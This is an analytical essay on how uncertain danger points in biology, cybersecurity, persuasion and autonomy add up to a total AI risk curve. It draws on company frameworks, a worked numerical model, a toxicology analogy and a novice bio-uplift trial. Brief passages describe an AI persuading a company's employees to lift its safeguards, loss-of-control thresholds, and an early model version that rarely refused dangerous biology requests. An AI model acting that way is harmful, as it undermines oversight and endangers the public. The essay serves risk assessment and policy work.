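# How separate danger points in biology, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy add up to total AI risk

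## What are danger points, and what does a curve of total AI risk show?

Artificial intelligence systems now write software, look for flaws in computer networks, advise on laboratory work and argue with people about politics. Each of these abilities can help someone cause harm. Companies and governments that plan for the worst outcomes usually consider one domain at a time, and the domains that come up often are biology, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. A domain's danger point is the level of capability at which severe harm becomes a real possibility. Each of the four domains presumably has one, but nobody knows exactly where any of them lies.

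The total risk curve plots the expected harm from all the domains combined against AI's general capability. If the curve rises in a few large steps, companies or states can try to agree to stop before each one. If it rises smoothly, they have to find some other basis for setting a limit. Much of the disagreement over whether AI risk is "gradual" or "sudden" comes from people drawing different curves, so it is especially important to define which curve is meant.

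### The four domains

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, reported that every major attempt he knew of to identify dangerous AI capabilities covered these four domains or closely related ones. For each domain, he then tried to describe an ability that would justify burdensome precautions. He looked for threats with some real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

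In biology, the AI system would stand in for a human expert. Past the danger point, a person with a college education and some time and money, but no deep expertise, could get advice good enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI system than without it. For a sense of scale, Karnofsky points to COVID-19, which cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output.

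In cybersecurity, passing the danger point would let a state with moderate resources attack computer networks as skilfully as the best intelligence services, perhaps disabling many power and water plants. A narrower ability might be enough, such as finding exploitable software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Karnofsky is less confident about the damage in this domain. His main example, the NotPetya attack of 2017, cost an estimated $10 billion.

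The harm from persuasion is harder to estimate. Karnofsky's candidate danger point is AI that can change far more minds per dollar than professional campaigners can. People could use it to tilt elections or to turn money into political power more easily. In the extreme case, an AI system could persuade a company's own employees to lift its safeguards.

Autonomy covers AI systems that gather resources or do consequential work with no person involved. Karnofsky singles out the ability to do AI research, meaning that a system could do everything the main research teams at a top AI company do, for a similar cost. Much of the danger would be indirect, because such a system could speed up progress in every other area. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats automated AI research differently from biology and cybersecurity, tying its proposed limit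 to the pace of AI progress rather than to expected harm. This suggests that adding up all four domains in a single unit will be difficult.

The list of domains is not settled, either. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on three domains, which do not include persuasion: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Counting one danger point per domain is also a simplification, since Karnofsky lists two for biological and chemical weapons (helping a novice, and helping a state programme build something worse) and two for cyber.

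### Danger points and trigger thresholds

A danger point is a fact about the world, while a trigger threshold is the capability level at which someone has decided, in a policy, law or agreement, that safeguards or limits begin to apply. The two can be far apart, though people often talk as if they were the same.

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has capability levels named High and Critical. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI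 was rewriting the framework. A rewrite can move the Critical threshold, but it doesn't change what Astra could do to a hospital's network.

Danger points can move too, but only when the world changes. Karnofsky notes that tight enough control over DNA synthesis and other key materials might limit the biological risk even if AI advice became excellent. As he puts it, "No AI risk is only about AI." A country that improves its defences therefore moves the danger point further away.

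Companies disagree on where to put their trigger thresholds, which is some evidence that the thresholds are rough guesses at the danger points. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' wording on cyber risk. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm expected from a model, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could count as High at OpenAI without triggering anything at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes company thresholds for often leaving unclear whether they concern a model's raw capability or its capability in the hands of a particular user, such as a novice or an expert.

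The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold that companies apply in sequence. A model crosses an enabling capability threshold when its abilities could make extreme harm possible if the company released it with no extra safeguards. An acceptable training or deployment threshold then determines whether the company may go ahead with such a model once safeguards are in place. For example, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released a model to a small group of vetted customers doing authorised security work. OpenAI had rated the model Critical, which put it over the capability threshold, but judged the limited release acceptable.

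Deployment decisions also need a baseline. A popular choice is to measure only how much risk a new model adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a company using this baseline may find the addition small every time, yet many small additions from many companies can still produce a large rise in total risk, which it calls "risk creep".

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

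All the company lines above are more or less capability thresholds, defined by what an AI system can do. A risk threshold is defined by an amount of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because people care about risk, and capability is a proxy for it.

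Companies mostly use capability thresholds because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains, capability is easier to measure. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no such record. However, capability thresholds are only loosely connected to harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives it only partial credit because OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

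Even with better data, risk thresholds would be difficult to set because someone has to decide how much risk is too much. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises discussions in which participants framed this question as "how safe is safe enough?" and warned that a numerical probability can hide the value judgement inside it.

### Risk and expected harm

The word "risk" has at least four meanings in this literature. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the event's consequences. The fourth meaning is expected harm. When several outcomes are possible, expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its size.

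For deliberate attacks, Anterola and colleagues break expected harm into three factors:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In a hypothetical example without AI, criminals make 200 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 1% succeed, and each success costs $50 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm rises to $400 million a year, of which AI has added $300 million. These two modest changes quadruple the harm because they multiply, and a test that measures only one of them may show nothing alarming.

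Anterola and colleagues also scale expected harm up or down according to who can access the model. A model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download may do more harm than the same model behind a company's website, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. A total risk curve therefore needs fixed assumptions about release and society's defences. Otherwise, two equally capable models could have quite different levels of risk.

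### The horizontal axis: one number for capability

Drawing the curve also requires a single number for general AI capability, and no such number really exists. One system may be excellent at finding software flaws but mediocre at giving laboratory advice, while another may be the reverse. Using a single axis is a simplification that works to the extent that the different abilities improve together.

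In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a single number, perplexity, as a yardstick for the whole industry and a basis for shared limits on development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's figures (on a logarithmic scale) run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Models' abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics jumped sharply below 0.80, and at around 0.76 the models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics with some consistency.

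Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki had already conceded the comparability problem. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he also cautioned that perplexity matches no task that anyone cares about, that it misses the large gains from letting a model reason step by step, and that it has an unknown floor, near which small improvements in the score would correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

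If equal distances on the capability axis stand for unequal gains in ability, the same AI systems and the same harms can produce a steep curve on one scale and a gentle curve on another. Any claim that total risk rises smoothly therefore applies only to a particular measure of capability.

### Three vertical axes

Three different quantities can go on the vertical axis, and people slide between them without noticing.

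The historical record of harm from catastrophes stays at zero for a long time and then, perhaps, jumps to something enormous. A long period without harm is weak evidence of safety if catastrophes would be rare anyway.

The total risk curve shows expected harm given what we know, so it depends on the state of our knowledge as well as the state of AI. If biologists established exactly how capable a system must be to help a novice build a weapon, the curve would change shape even though no AI system had changed.

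The probability of at least one catastrophe does not reflect how large the catastrophe is. Suppose that at a given level of capability there is a 1% chance per year of a $1 trillion disaster in biology, so expected harm is $10 billion a year. Adding an independent 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster in cybersecurity almost doubles the probability of at least one disaster, to 1.99%, but raises expected harm by only a tenth, to $11 billion a year. A probability also cannot rise above 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten, even where expected harm is still rising.

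Expected harm also has a weakness, because it doesn't show how much of the total comes from a few extreme outcomes. A certain loss of $10 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 trillion have the same expected harm, but most people would not treat them as equal. Expected harm is still the natural choice for a total, because the figures for separate domains can be added together.

### What "smooth" means

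A total risk curve is smooth if no small rise in capability accounts for a large share of the total risk. "Small" and "large" are matters of judgement, but some cases are clear. Suppose expected harm grows with the square of capability, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last one-point rise, from 99 to 100, then contributes about 2% of the total, so the curve is smooth. If a one-point rise contributed half the total, the curve would have a step.

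The squared curve is far from a straight line, with half of its total risk arriving after capability passes 71. Smooth growth can be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for trends like that of world economic output, which follows one accelerating pattern over 10,000 years but still looks like an explosion at the industrial revolution. A smooth curve isn't necessarily safe, because it can reach the same height as a stepped one and has no obvious place to stop on the way up.

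This debate is easy to confuse with an older one about whether AI progress itself is continuous. *Continuity Assumptions* describes how little headway two of the older debate's main participants, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, made with each other after years of discussion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supports the view that progress is continuous. It says that some techniques start to help only once models pass a certain size, but that overall performance can still improve smoothly and abrupt jumps are rare across technologies.

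*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* raises the opposite concern. Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for four decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would have lost 90%. Skill rose steadily, but the likely winner changed within a decade. The example shows that evidence of steady progress cannot settle the shape of the risk curve. It doesn't show that total risk must jump, because it concerns a single contest and total risk is a sum over several domains. Even on a smooth curve, though, total risk can rise a long way in one release if a company's next model is far more capable than its last.

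### Where the question comes from

Climate policy went through the same debate earlier, over whether to describe risk as a threshold or a curve. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 committed its members to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, which suggests a threshold, and governments later settled on temperature limits such as 2°C. Many economists instead used a curve on which each extra fraction of a degree does somewhat more damage than the last. The two approaches lead to different negotiating goals, and researchers have since run experiments on how well people cooperate under each.

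Published work on AI covers the parts of this question separately. Companies and their critics have written at length about thresholds in single domains, and Anterola and colleagues add up expected harm over different routes of attack. Kasirzadeh compares gradual AI risk to climate change and argues that many smaller disruptions could weaken society until some trigger brings an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also concerns existential risk from incremental AI development. Both are about damage building up over time, which differs from expected harm rising smoothly with capability. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses when sudden jumps in AI systems go together with rare, extreme outcomes that dominate the total. Perrier also notes that there is little empirical data about AI risk.

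Nobody seems to have published the full argument for AI, which starts with separate, uncertain danger points, works out the shape of their sum, and uses that shape to choose what an agreement should limit. The second and third steps come largely from climate economics, laboratory games about cooperation, and the way older industries manage hazards. These sources fit AI imperfectly. For example, climate negotiators have a temperature scale that all sides accept, but the people who would negotiate over AI do not yet have an equivalent.

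## How do separate danger points add up to a smooth curve?

The shape of the total risk curve depends on how much harm lies beyond each danger point and how precisely we know where those points are. The total rises in steps if we know their locations, but smoothly if we are uncertain enough about them, even though every domain still has its danger point.

### From a staircase to a curve

Suppose we know the exact level of AI capability at which one domain becomes dangerous. Below that danger point, the domain adds no severe harm. At that point, its expected harm jumps to some amount w, say in dollars per year, and stays there. In reality, the harm would probably keep growing as AI systems improved, but a flat step simplifies the sums and is the hardest case in which to get a smooth total. With four domains whose danger points are known, total expected harm rises like a staircase, and the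 height of each step is the harm its domain adds.

Now suppose nobody knows where the danger point lies. At capability c, it may lie at or below c, in which case the expected harm is w, or above c, in which case the harm is zero. If F(c) is the probability that it lies at or below c, the expected harm from the domain is w × F(c). Adding up the domains gives the total risk curve:

R(c) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(c)

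Here wᵢ is the harm in domain i, and Fᵢ(c) is the probability that that domain's danger point lies at or below c. Each Fᵢ starts near zero and rises towards one, steeply if people know roughly where the danger point is and slowly if they don't.

This works even if the danger points are not independent, because expected values still add. But the formula assumes that passing one danger point doesn't change the harm in the other domains, which may well be false.

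R(c) is also an average of staircases. If you drew thousands of them, each with its steps where the danger points might plausibly be, the sharp steps would fall in different places from one drawing to the next, so the average height would rise gradually.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Capability runs from 0 to 100, and the harms in the four domains add up to 100 units. Each danger point follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, so there is about a 68% chance that it lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

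| Domain | Mean of danger point | Standard deviation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 40 | 8 | 10 |
| Persuasion | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Biology | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Autonomy | 70 | 12 | 40 |

A capability of 50 is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean danger point for cybersecurity. The probability that capability has passed that danger point is therefore 0.894, and cybersecurity contributes 8.9 of its 10 units. For persuasion, 50 is exactly the mean, and the contribution is 5.0. For biology, 50 is one standard deviation below the mean, which gives a probability of 0.159 and a contribution of 6.3. Autonomy contributes 1.9, which brings the total to 22.2.

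The next table repeats this calculation at other levels. The staircase column shows the total if each danger point lay exactly at its mean. Contributions may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Capability | Staircase | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Biology | Autonomy | Smooth total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.7 |
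| 50 | 20 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 22.2 |
| 60 | 60 | 9.9 | 7.5 | 20.0 | 8.1 | 45.5 |
| 70 | 100 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 33.7 | 20.0 | 72.7 |
| 80 | 100 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 39.1 | 31.9 | 90.8 |
| 90 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 98.0 |

Moving from 59 to 60 adds 40 units on the staircase, while no one-point rise on the smooth curve adds more than about 2.8 units.

The two columns also differ in where the risk begins. A government that trusted the staircase could allow AI to reach a capability of 39 and expect no severe harm. On the smooth curve, expected harm at 39 is 7.7 units, because the cybersecurity danger point may well lie lower than the best guess, and the others might too. Uncertainty moves some of the expected harm to lower capabilities, though a danger point could also lie higher than expected.

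The curve is smooth mainly because the standard deviations are wide, so it matters whether real uncertainty is nearly as wide. For autonomy it probably is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that researchers can't yet set precise thresholds for when an ability would pose a realistic threat of people losing control of an AI system. Even where they agree that an ability matters, they disagree about which narrower abilities make it up. In biology, Anterola and colleagues say that a key missing input is expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of making a weapon.

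### Three sources of smoothness

A total risk curve can be smooth for three different reasons: people are uncertain where the danger points are, the danger points differ between domains, and each domain may contain many smaller danger points.

In the worked example, uncertainty about the danger points accounts for nearly all the smoothing, and the spread between domains adds a little. If all four danger points were known to lie at 60, one point of capability would add all 100 units of harm. Spreading the known points over 40, 50, 60 and 70 cuts the largest increase in harm from one point of capability to 40 units. If the danger points instead all had a mean of 60 but kept their uncertainty, the largest increase would be about 3.7 units. Combining spread and uncertainty lowers it to 2.8. Spread alone doesn't produce a smooth curve because four steps are too few to look like a slope.

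In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analysed a small neural network learning a task made up of many separate components. The network makes almost no progress on a component for a long time and then learns it abruptly. Its total error still falls along a smooth curve because it learns different components at different times.

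This result holds only when there are many components and their strengths differ widely. Otherwise the network learns them too close together in time for the drops to blend into a smooth curve. In the case Ren and colleagues work out, the learning time grows as a power of a component's rank in strength. If the exponent is one, the tenth-strongest component takes roughly ten times as long to learn as the strongest. The parallel with risk is only mathematical, but it suggests that total risk would need far more than four danger points to rise smoothly, unless the smoothness comes from our ignorance.

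A single domain can produce a smooth curve because it contains many danger points. In cybersecurity, a criminal gang and an intelligence service need different amounts of help, a hospital is easier to break into than a military network, and an attack that uses a stolen password requires different skills from one that exploits an unknown software flaw. Suppose cybersecurity covered 100 kinds of target, each with a known danger point, spaced evenly between 30 and 50. Its 10 units of harm would then arrive in 100 steps of 0.1 units, and the domain's curve would be nearly smooth even with no uncertainty about the danger points. The formula stays the same, but Fᵢ(c) now means the share of the domain's harm that AI of capability c can bring about.

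*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* says capability alone gives an incomplete picture of risk and recommends building scenarios that connect particular uses of AI to particular harms. Each scenario could have its own danger point.

This spread probably varies a lot between domains. Cyberattacks come in many sizes, and the small ones are common. In biology, most of the expected harm may come from a few routes to a pandemic. If so, listing dozens of lesser routes would hardly smooth the curve.

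### A smooth expectation of an abrupt event

Even a single danger point produces a smooth curve if its location is uncertain. If biology were the only domain in the example, its expected harm would climb from almost nothing at 30 to almost 40 units at 90, and no one-point rise would add more than about 1.6 units. Expected harm would rise gradually because each step slightly increases the chance of having passed the danger point, but the actual harm would still come in one jump.

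A smooth curve of expected harm is therefore no evidence that harm will arrive gradually, or that small harms will come first as a warning. Either conclusion requires the danger points to be spread out within domains, or at least between them.

Smoothness that comes from uncertainty can also disappear when people learn more. Suppose that biology's danger point is at either 50 or 70, with equal chances. At a capability of 60, the expected harm from biology is 20 of its 40 units. A study that found the exact danger point would change that figure to 0 or 40. Until the results come in, their expected average is still 20, so the smooth curve is the right one to use. But an agreement that depends on the curve staying smooth also depends on nobody finding out where the danger point is.

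The curve's smoothness is more robust when it comes from many small steps spread within a domain. Better research would locate those steps more exactly, but there would still be many of them.

### When the sum stays stepped

One domain might account for most of the harm. If the example is changed to put 85 units of harm in biology and 5 in each of the other domains, the result depends on how well people know biology's danger point. The table shows how much of the total risk is added between capabilities of 58 and 62.

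| Harm in biology | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 units | 11 units | 32 units |
| 85 of 100 units | 14 units | 59 units |

Concentrating the harm in biology makes little difference while the uncertainty is wide, because the total then follows biology's own curve, which is smooth. Once the standard deviation shrinks to 2, more than half of all the risk arrives within four points of capability. With 85 units in biology, the other domains barely smooth the total, so a single good study can turn a gradual rise into a sudden jump by narrowing the uncertainty. Even when biology carries only 40 units, a third of the total arrives within those four points, which is too much for the curve to count as smooth.

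The sum can also stay stepped because the gaps between danger points are wide compared with the uncertainty about them. For two domains with equal harms and equal standard deviations, the rule is simple. The total has two separate steep stretches if the means are more than two standard deviations apart, and otherwise the two merge into one. (The heights of men and women behave in the same way: the averages differ, but by too little for a chart of everyone's height to have two humps.)

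Biology and autonomy have means 10 points apart and standard deviations of 10 and 12, so their rises merge easily. If both standard deviations were 3, the two domains together would add about 5.3 units per point of capability near 60 and again near 70, but only 2.7 halfway between. Policymakers could then recognise a slower stretch between two steep rises.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) applies a stricter test to a similar question about AI training. A model learns in stages if each skill finishes developing before the next begins to emerge. In one illustration, a skill develops by going from 5% to 95% of its full strength. For a normal distribution, that range spans about 3.3 standard deviations. By this test, danger points 10 points apart would form distinct stages only if their standard deviations were below about 3.

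There is no sharp boundary between stepwise and smooth learning. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu et al., 2026) derives both from the same equations. When a network starts training with smaller weights, it picks up new features further apart in time, and the plateaus between them become visible. When many of these steps are too close together to tell apart, they merge into a smooth curve.

Merged steps do not always form a smooth curve, however. Two danger points at 60 and 61, each with a standard deviation of 1, would merge into a single, very large step. The total is smooth only if the merged rise is also wide compared with the change in capability that people care about, such as the gap between one model and the next.

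### The same dispute in toxicology

A person's body can often cope with a small dose of a pollutant, and harm begins only above some threshold, which differs from person to person. Toxicologists have long argued over whether a whole population then has a threshold too. The problem of spread within a domain is the same, with capability in place of dose and attackers or targets in place of people.

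In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a Johns Hopkins research institute convened a workshop of 17 experts. In *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, White, Cote and colleagues (2008) concluded that several features of human populations "tend to smooth and linearize" the dose-response relation. People vary in sensitivity. Some are already ill, or nearly ill, through the same process that the pollutant aggravates, and many have already taken in other pollutants. A small extra dose can therefore push someone past the threshold for harm.

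White and colleagues pointed to studies of air pollution, lead, radiation and secondhand smoke, which found no evident thresholds in large populations. Almost all the participants wanted to assume a straight line with no threshold unless there was good evidence for something else. A small minority had reservations because the body can repair damage.

Lorenz Rhomberg of Gradient, a consulting firm, objected in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate* (2009). He accepted that variation between people may broaden the curve but denied that it makes the curve straight. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* (Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) gives the full reasoning.

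One argument is that the factors behind a person's sensitivity to a chemical multiply. If one person absorbs three times as much of the chemical as another, and a difference in metabolism makes its effect five times stronger, the combined difference is fifteenfold. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The share of people whose thresholds lie below a given dose then follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the lowest doses.

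Risk can rise in proportion to dose, starting from zero, only if some people have thresholds of practically zero. Rhomberg and colleagues think such thresholds are rare because the body can regulate itself. They compare assuming that some people have them to assuming that a millionth of a gram of aspirin would cause gut bleeding in at least some people.

They also argue that poor measurements can make a real threshold look like a smooth line. Studies of air pollution often estimate what people breathe from a few central monitoring stations, so they assign many people the wrong dose. Rhomberg and colleagues cite 2002 simulations by Brauer and colleagues in which every person had the same sharp threshold. When the simulations included measurement errors as large as those in real studies, the results looked like a straight line with no threshold.

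Burke, Dominici and colleagues, who wrote up the workshop, had already replied to Rhomberg's original letter in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses* (2009). They denied that measurement error and a narrow range of doses could entirely explain the straight lines. They cited two studies as evidence that statistical smoothing methods can detect a threshold even when measurements are very poor.

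The 2011 paper then disputed both studies. According to Rhomberg and colleagues, one of them had simulated data with a true threshold, and its method chose the threshold model between 52% (barely better than chance) and 90% of the time, depending on the size of the error and the position of the threshold. Burke and colleagues had also made a concession by quoting the view that a straight line at low doses is "speculative" but reasonable for public health purposes when no scientific evidence contradicts it.

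Each side's affiliations may give it a reason to favour its position, though they don't settle the science. People from Johns Hopkins, the EPA, California's environmental agency and Clark University wrote the workshop report, so the group included regulators and staff of both organisations that had sponsored the workshop. Rhomberg's co-authors in 2011 came from universities, research organisations and Dow Chemical. A chemical manufacturer has an obvious interest in thresholds, because a rule without them implies that every exposure carries some risk. A regulator may find a straight line convenient, because it gives credit for every reduction in pollution.

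### What carries over to AI

Rhomberg and colleagues have the stronger mathematical argument. Variation alone spreads a curve out, but making it straight requires something more. Total AI risk could still follow a smooth curve, because a smooth curve can bend. In the worked example, raising capability from 30 to 40 adds 6.6 units of expected harm, while raising it from 60 to 70 adds 27.2. We therefore can't assume that risk is proportional to capability, or that an agreement to give up a tenth of the planned gain in capability would avoid a tenth of the added risk.

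The workshop's point about people who are already nearly ill may apply to some domains but not others. Criminals already attack computer networks, and some of their attempts presumably only just fail. A little help from AI could turn a few of those failures into successes, so the risk curve for cybersecurity could start rising at low levels of AI capability. Deliberately caused pandemics have no comparable background rate, so fewer people are likely to be close to succeeding, and a real threshold for the whole domain is more plausible.

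The warning about measurement error also applies to AI, because capability tests are noisy. Suppose biology's danger point were at 60, and a test measured capability with an error whose standard deviation was 5 points. If all true capability levels in the region were equally likely before the test, a model that scored 55 would have about a 16% chance of having passed the danger point, and a model that scored 65 would have about an 84% chance. The sudden step in risk at 60 would therefore look like a gradual slope when plotted against test scores.

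A company that has only the score should use the curve, since it correctly describes the expected harm at each score, but should not conclude from it that danger grows gradually with capability. Better tests would help only modestly. If the danger point has a standard deviation of 10 and independent test error has a standard deviation of 5, the combined standard deviation is about 11.2. A perfect test would reduce that only to 10, and the curve would look much the same.

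Toxicologists can count illnesses and deaths across large populations, but AI has no such record of catastrophes. Rhomberg and colleagues advise studying how a harm comes about rather than trusting the apparent shape of a curve, and that advice therefore seems even more useful for AI. In biology, researchers could find out which laboratory steps novices fail at. If a single step stops almost everyone, one new AI ability could remove the obstacle for all of them at once, and the domain's risk curve would have a real jump. If different novices fail at different steps, the curve is more likely to be smooth.

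The workshop also usefully proposed stating, with a given degree of confidence, that the risk to a person at a certain percentile of sensitivity does not exceed a certain level. The percentile covers differences between people, and the confidence covers what scientists don't know. A cybersecurity estimate could similarly give the expected harm from attackers up to the 90th percentile of skill, and the forecasters' confidence in that figure. Readers could then tell how much of a curve's smoothness comes from differences between attackers and would remain if the research improved.

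## Where do the danger points in biology, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy lie?

The worked example gave each danger point a mean and a standard deviation. Nobody can supply those numbers for real AI systems, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from trials in which people or AI systems attempt safe versions of dangerous tasks, and from companies' announcements that a model has reached a level in their safety policies. Each level is a trigger threshold, so reaching it doesn't prove that the model has passed the danger point.

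As of December 2026, AI seems closest to its danger point in cybersecurity, and may have passed it for poorly defended targets. In biology, the best trial is too small and too old to show whether AI has reached the danger point. AI already out-argues human experts, but people disagree about how much persuasive power would be dangerous. Autonomy is the hardest domain to judge, because the danger depends on what AI systems tend to do as well as what they can do.

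### Biology

In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk, and it gave GPT-5 the same rating in August. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but gave the rating as a precaution.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also rates that model High for biology, and OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the same rating in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The same rating therefore covers sixteen months of models, so it is a poor guide to how close any of them is to the danger point. Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with new models) use two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1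 and CB-2.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had the internet, but only a randomly chosen half also had AI: the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

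All participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

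The results on smaller steps look somewhat better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

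So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Before the results came in, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were much too high, which is a reason to be cautious about using expert forecasts to locate danger points.

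The trial also gives some evidence about whether most novices fail at the same step. Growing cells was easier than the researchers expected, while assembling DNA and producing a virus were much harder. AI models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use. A later model that got these right could help many novices past that obstacle at once, although producing the virus would still stop some of them.

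The trial may understate how much AI can help a determined attacker, because it used models that are now more than a year old and the participants were not skilled at using them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. It may also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

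Other evidence suggests more uplift. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Hong and colleagues think such tests may exaggerate how much AI helps in a laboratory. Novices, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

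More recent tests show no obvious leap in biological ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes compared with earlier models. Its most serious finding was that, with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused a set of dangerous requests that earlier models had usually refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. The practical risk from a model can therefore change within weeks, even if its knowledge of biology stays the same.

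OpenAI has started to run tests relevant to biology's second danger point, which concerns help for experts rather than novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. The other measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms a model can carry out. After reading the same card, Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating for biology, but he was not confident of this.

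Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical limit for biology. The newest models may already have passed the danger point for novices, or they may still be well short of it. A larger trial with 2026 models would probably narrow that range more than further written tests would.

### Cybersecurity

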